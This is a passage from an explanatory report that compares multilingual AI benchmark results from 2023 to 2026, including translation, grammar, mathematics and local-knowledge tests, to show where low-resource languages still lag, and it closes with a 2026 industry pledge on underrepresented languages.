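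Some of the mismatch comes from the test itself. In one published example, GPT-5.4 says it cannot write or speak "Q34057", a database code for Tagalog, and then translates Tagalog. Models also identified the language of a sentence correctly only 56% to 74% of the time, but the prompt asked for a two-letter code, which many small languages do not have.

The best scores in the table may be close to the highest the method can measure. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran GlotLID on genuine text, it gave the exact expected label 90.0% of the time in class 0 and 88.5% in class 1. Gemini's scores of 89.3% and 90.8% are about the same. GlotLID's mistakes should affect all the models about equally, so GPT-5.4's lower score in class 0 probably reflects a real weakness, though class 0 contains only 14 languages.

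Mukherjee and colleagues also tested five mostly older and smaller models. In class 0, Llama 3.2 1B stayed in the requested language 49% of the time and Qwen 2.5 3B 21%. Both are from 2024. The 2026 models did much better, but they are also far larger, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the newer generation.

Staying in the right language is a poor guide to writing quality. GPT-5.4 was the best translator of the five main models but the second worst at staying in class 0 languages. A text can pass the language detector and still be ungrammatical or make no sense.

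Their translation scores are not comparable with the 2023 results, although both use chrF++ and about 200 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 30.0 when translating out of English, below the 33.1 that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) scored in 2023, but it is very unlikely to be the worse translator. The two studies set up the task differently, and the newer one used instructions that NLLB had translated into each language, with weaker results in the lowest classes.

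### Quality of generated text

RWS, a translation and language services company whose TrainAI division also made M-GATE, rated the quality of text that models generated in several languages. *RWS study finds multilingual AI gaps are narrowing* (Williams, 2026) reported in April that Google's Gemini Pro scored above 4.5 out of 5 in Kinyarwanda, a language in which earlier models had struggled to write coherently. GPT and Claude Sonnet models improved too, and the gap between English and lower-resource languages narrowed considerably.

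Kinyarwanda looks much weaker in M-GATE, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.57, equivalent to about 3.3 on a five-point scale. Both results can be right because M-GATE's sentences are deliberately hard and a translator has to express everything in them, whereas a model writing freely can stick to words and constructions it knows. A model may therefore write a good product description in Kinyarwanda but still lose part of the meaning when translating a contract.

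RWS also found that the latest GPT model did worse than smaller models on several writing tasks where its predecessor had kept up with them. It recommends that companies test each new release on their own tasks and keep people reviewing the output. RWS sells language expertise, so this advice serves its interests, and Williams's article relies on RWS's own account of the study. But M-GATE's scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 show similar regressions, as do Claude Sonnet 4's exam results.

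## Which languages and abilities remain far behind?

Scores on exams and translation tests have risen in a few dozen languages. OpenAI's translated MMLU covers 14 languages besides English, M-GATE covers 30, and Global-MMLU covers 42. Joshi and colleagues placed 2,191 languages in their lowest resource class. The exams also mostly test knowledge and reading. Researchers who tested more languages, or tested grammar and local knowledge, have found much more uneven results, including in models from 2026.

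### Languages that the exams leave out

Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, tested three models on questions about 2,660 languages. They drew on the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of up to 192 features per language, such as word order and the size of the consonant inventory. They turned each feature into a multiple-choice question in English, such as whether a language uses the same word for "hand" and "arm".

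Knowing such facts about a language is different from being able to use it. Most English speakers couldn't say how many consonants English has. But these facts matter to linguists who have begun to use models to help describe endangered languages.

| Model or strategy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer worldwide | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.5% |
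| Gemma 3 27B | 24.6% |
| Guessing | 23.4% |

GPT-4o scored 17 points lower than it would have by ignoring the language in question and choosing the most common answer among the world's languages for each question. Gemma scored only slightly better than guessing.

All three models did better in higher resource classes. The pattern was clearest among 100 languages that the atlas's editors chose for their diversity, each with at least 95 recorded features. For these languages, the rank correlation between resource class and GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.73, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with class. Across the whole database it was 0.23, probably because many languages have few recorded features, which makes their scores noisy. GPT-4o answered 70% of questions about Hebrew and English correctly, but 28% about Imonda, a language of Papua New Guinea, and 25% about Maricopa, a language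 of Arizona. The number of Wikipedia articles in a language was the best predictor of accuracy.

The questions are hard even for well-documented languages. Gemma correctly answered only 39% of the questions about English, so its low scores on other languages partly reflect trouble with linguistic terminology. The study includes no model newer than Gemma 3, from early 2025.

*Global PIQA* (2025) covers newer models and tests whether they can use the languages for everyday reasoning. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built it, and the team has since added results for models from 2026. One half of the test consists of 103 four-option questions about matters such as the properties of objects. These were machine-translated from English into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected every translation.

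Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model in the study, averaged 91.0% in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones. It averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa. In all but six languages, at least one model, open or closed, scored 90% or higher. The exceptions included four languages of Nigeria, where the best scores were 66% in Urhobo, 60% in Isoko, 37% in Idoma and 33% in Ekpeye. With about 100 questions, the margin of error at 33% is 9 points, so no model did measurably better in Ekpeye than the 25% expected from guessing.

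The test could include only languages with a willing native-speaking contributor, so models probably do worse on average in the languages it left out. Translation is also harder for languages far from English. The Ekpeye translator had to drop two questions because the language has no words for north, south, east and west. At least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for "dissolve" and "melt", which helped rule out a question about sugar.

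### Grammar

Researchers often test grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail, only one of which is correct. An English example is "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". A language model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested six families of open-weight models on 121,305 such pairs in 101 languages. It grouped the languages by how much text each has in a collection drawn from Common Crawl. The table gives the average score for the largest model tested in each family, before and after post-training. The last column divides the drop after post-training by the pretrained model's margin above chance.

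| Tokens of web text | Languages | Pretrained | Post-trained | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

Every model scored between 61% and 69% in the lowest group, while the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B both scored above 98% in the highest.

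For 13 of the 36 languages in the lowest group, the team could not even translate a full one-sentence prompt. That group includes dead languages such as Gothic, so the group above it, which includes Gujarati, Welsh and Breton, is a better guide to languages in daily use. In that higher group, the pretrained models preferred the wrong sentence about one time in six.

Post-training lowered accuracy in every group. The lowest group lost the fewest percentage points, but it had started closest to chance and lost the largest share of its margin above it. Chen and Jumelet describe this as a tax that falls most heavily on low-resource languages. Gemma 4 31B lost the most overall, falling from 85.6% to 76.1%. It even misjudged the English pair above, which it had judged correctly before post-training.

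It is less certain how much grammar the models lost. Chen and Jumelet scored the pretrained models on plain text and the post-trained ones inside a chat format, where a lone sentence may be an odd thing for a model to predict. When they asked each model which of the two sentences was correct, post-training made little difference. The average went from 70.1% to 69.6%, and Gemma 4 fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%. The post-trained Gemma therefore did better when asked directly than its probabilities would suggest, so some of the apparent loss probably comes from the way it was measured.

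Putting a short sentence that names the language before each pair, such as "This is a sentence in German" written in German, raised the post-trained average from 78.3% to 80.6%. The gain was larger in languages with less text. A model may sometimes fail because it has not identified the language.

These pairs cover only agreement, where a verb or participle must match its subject in number, person or gender. M-GATE's grammar task is broader. For each of its 30 languages, three linguists wrote sentences that depend on rules English does not have. In Finnish, "to Thailand" is *Thaimaahan*, but several models accepted *Thaimaaseen*. In Fijian, the verb for eating changes form when the sentence mentions what someone ate. Models receive one sentence at a time and classify it as correct or faulty. Each language has 50 sentences of each kind.

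Burkert and colleagues score this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP is the number of faulty sentences the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepts, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, flags about 39 of 50 faulty sentences and accepts about 29 of 50 correct ones, so it judges about 68 in 100 correctly. These counts give a score of (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) ÷ √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40), or 0.37, close to its reported average of 0.36. The median model scores −0.02, no better than guessing.

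These scores are low because Burkert and colleagues chose sentences that models find hard. A linguist could submit a sentence only if it fooled at least two of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, and the team then kept the hardest ones. Models that make the same mistakes as those five can score below zero, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B gets −0.34. On a sample of sentences that the linguists had written and checked but that were not selected for difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scored 0.90, up from 0.18. With equal numbers of faulty and correct sentences, a score of 0.94 means about 97% right. Strong models can catch ordinary mistakes but struggle with the subtle ones that careful proofreading is meant to find.

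Models mostly err by missing mistakes, and on average they flag only 44% of faulty sentences. Burkert and colleagues suggest that many of the missed mistakes are common among native speakers, so models have often seen them on the web and treat them as normal. Reasoning mode helps most models on this task but hurts a few. Grok 4.20's score fell from 0.20 to about zero with reasoning on, although its translations improved.

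Each language has its own sentences, so scores are comparable only within a language. In Nepali, newer models generally score higher than older ones. Models do no better than chance on the Japanese, Polish, Khmer and Fijian sets.

### Mathematics and general questions

GPT-5 solved school mathematics problems almost as well in Swahili as in English. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tests models on harder problems, from school level to olympiads, in 18 languages. These range from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language of Germany with about 7,000 speakers. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked machine translations of 500 problems in each language. A model's score is a weighted average of its accuracy at four levels of difficulty, with each level counting twice as much as the one below it.

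Averaged over 27 models, the score was 2.15 points lower in the 18 languages than in four high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish, but 4.86 in Amharic and Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia. Scores were generally better for languages in a higher resource class, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

The two-point gap is weak evidence of near parity because scores were low in every language. The team limited each answer to 2,000 tokens, and many models reached the limit before they finished. The smallest models solved almost nothing even in English, and a model that scores 5% in English cannot trail by more than 5 points elsewhere. The limit also affects Amharic more, because its script takes more tokens for the same problem. That cannot fully explain Amharic's gap, since Chuvash has the same gap and uses the Cyrillic alphabet.

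GPT-5.4's and Claude Haiku 4.5's scores varied much less across languages than the small models' scores did. The usual remedies, such as telling the model to reason in English or machine-translating the problem into a high-resource language, helped the smaller models little. Native speakers who read samples of the reasoning found it less coherent in the 18 languages, and the models often switched to English.

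In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models the same 50 general questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness against an answer sheet. The table shows average scores as a percentage of full marks.

| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
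| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

The overall gaps are 13.8 points in Kazakh and 16.7 in Mongolian, but without Aya Expanse they shrink to about 6 and 8 points. Aya Expanse often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language, and its Mongolian was garbled. Cohere built the model for 23 languages, which don't include Kazakh or Mongolian. Beibitkhan presents these results as the failure of a model built for more than 100 languages, but that description fits Cohere's earlier Aya-101.

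The other seven models wrote fluent Mongolian but were right less often than in English. Average fluency in Mongolian was 87.5%, as it would be if those seven had full marks and Aya had none. Their accuracy works out to about 70%, against 78.5% for all eight models in English. A Mongolian speaker would therefore get more wrong answers, and the writing would give no sign of the mistakes. The evidence is limited because there were only 50 questions and a language model judged the fluency.

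Beibitkhan also told the models to translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained 2 points in Kazakh and 4 in Mongolian. The five models in the top row of the table lost about a point.

### Local knowledge

The other half of *Global PIQA* tests the local knowledge that translated exams miss. Contributors wrote 100 two-choice questions directly in each of 136 language varieties. About 60% concern local foods, customs, holidays or other culture-specific topics.

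After correction for guessing, Gemma 4 31B scored 70% on these local-knowledge questions and 77% on the translated ones. Its raw averages were 84.9% and 82.4%, but random guessing gives 50% on the local questions, which have two options, and 25% on the translated ones, which have four.

The contrast is much sharper in some languages. The best model in Lingala, a major language of the two Congos, answered 92% of the translated questions correctly but only 72% of the local ones, or 89% and 44% after correction for guessing. The drop is similar in Plateau Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar. In these two languages, models seem to read well enough but lack the local knowledge. The best scores were also low in Sundanese (70%), which has tens of millions of speakers in Indonesia, in Meitei (63%), spoken in north-eastern India, and in Burushaski (59%), spoken in northern Pakistan. Some sets of questions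 are harder than others, so these scores can't be used to rank the languages.

Asking in English will not help if a model lacks the knowledge altogether. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, tested models in English and Igbo, using a test built from indigenous Igbo sources and checked by native speakers. Most models did badly in English and not significantly worse in Igbo. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Igbo. The language gap on a test like this is close to zero, even though the model serves Igbo speakers poorly in either language. Uzor and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions can hide the problem, because a model can often pick the right option by matching patterns.

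*MSQA* (2026), a set of short factual questions drawn from local sources, reports that general web search did not consistently close the gaps in cultural knowledge. It recommends training on more text written in the places concerned, preferably not translations, and connecting models to authoritative sources in the local language.

### English is not always the best language

All these comparisons treat English as the standard, which is usually but not always reasonable. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 short puzzles in 12 languages. In one, John deceived Mary and Mary deceived Lucy, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Forty native speakers of each language answered the same questions. The table shows estimated accuracy in percent for some of the languages.

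| Language | Humans | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

None of the models did best in English. GPT-4o was 10 points more accurate in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has far less text. All three models did worst in Japanese, even though it has the third-largest share of Common Crawl among the languages M-GATE lists. People, however, did better in Japanese than in any other language.

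The amount of text available in a language does not fully determine how well models handle it. Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy was higher in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish, and that similarity to English mattered less. Among languages in non-Latin scripts, those with more speakers did better, while the number of speakers made less difference among languages in the Latin script. But the study includes no low-resource languages, and even Catalan is in class 4 on Joshi and colleagues' scale. The study is good evidence against assuming that a model understands English best, but it provides little evidence about languages such as Yoruba or Quechua.

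### Filling in the missing data and tests

Models are not yet much help in writing tests for the languages they handle worst. Sixteen of the 146 groups that contributed local questions to *Global PIQA* had a language model draft their questions. Two of them reported the share of drafts that passed checking, which was 15% for one and 22% for the other. A group working on Tamil found the models' drafts consistently inadequate and did not use them.

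Local translation systems can reduce the work of correcting translations. For *PluraMath*, models from the Indian company Sarvam translated 500 problems into Hindi and Odia, and checkers changed fewer than 10 in each language. The commercial service DeepL translated the problems into Kazakh and Uzbek, and checkers revised all 500 in each, though some checkers may have been stricter than others. Hämmerl and colleagues also note that their method needs at least a basic translation system, which many of the smallest languages lack.

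The largest effort so far is a joint commitment that 60 organisations announced on 21 September 2026. It aims to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in AI models to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, along with the African language research network Masakhane and the Indian research group AI4Bharat. Meta, Alibaba and Cohere, which make several of the open-weight models that others adapt to small languages, are not on the list.

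The signatories plan to build shared, openly licensed language data, develop tests that track progress towards the goal, turn the data into models and applications any developer can use, and protect people's privacy and control over their data. The announcement gives no budget and does not define how well a model must perform before someone counts as able to use it.

The target is also a number of people, which favours larger languages. Joshi and colleagues' classes 0 and 1 have about a billion speakers each, but class 1 has only a tenth as many languages. A coalition that wanted to reach a billion people quickly would start with class 1, and could come close to its target without improving support for Ekpeye or Maricopa. The signatories expect to work out their governance and division of labour over the coming year.
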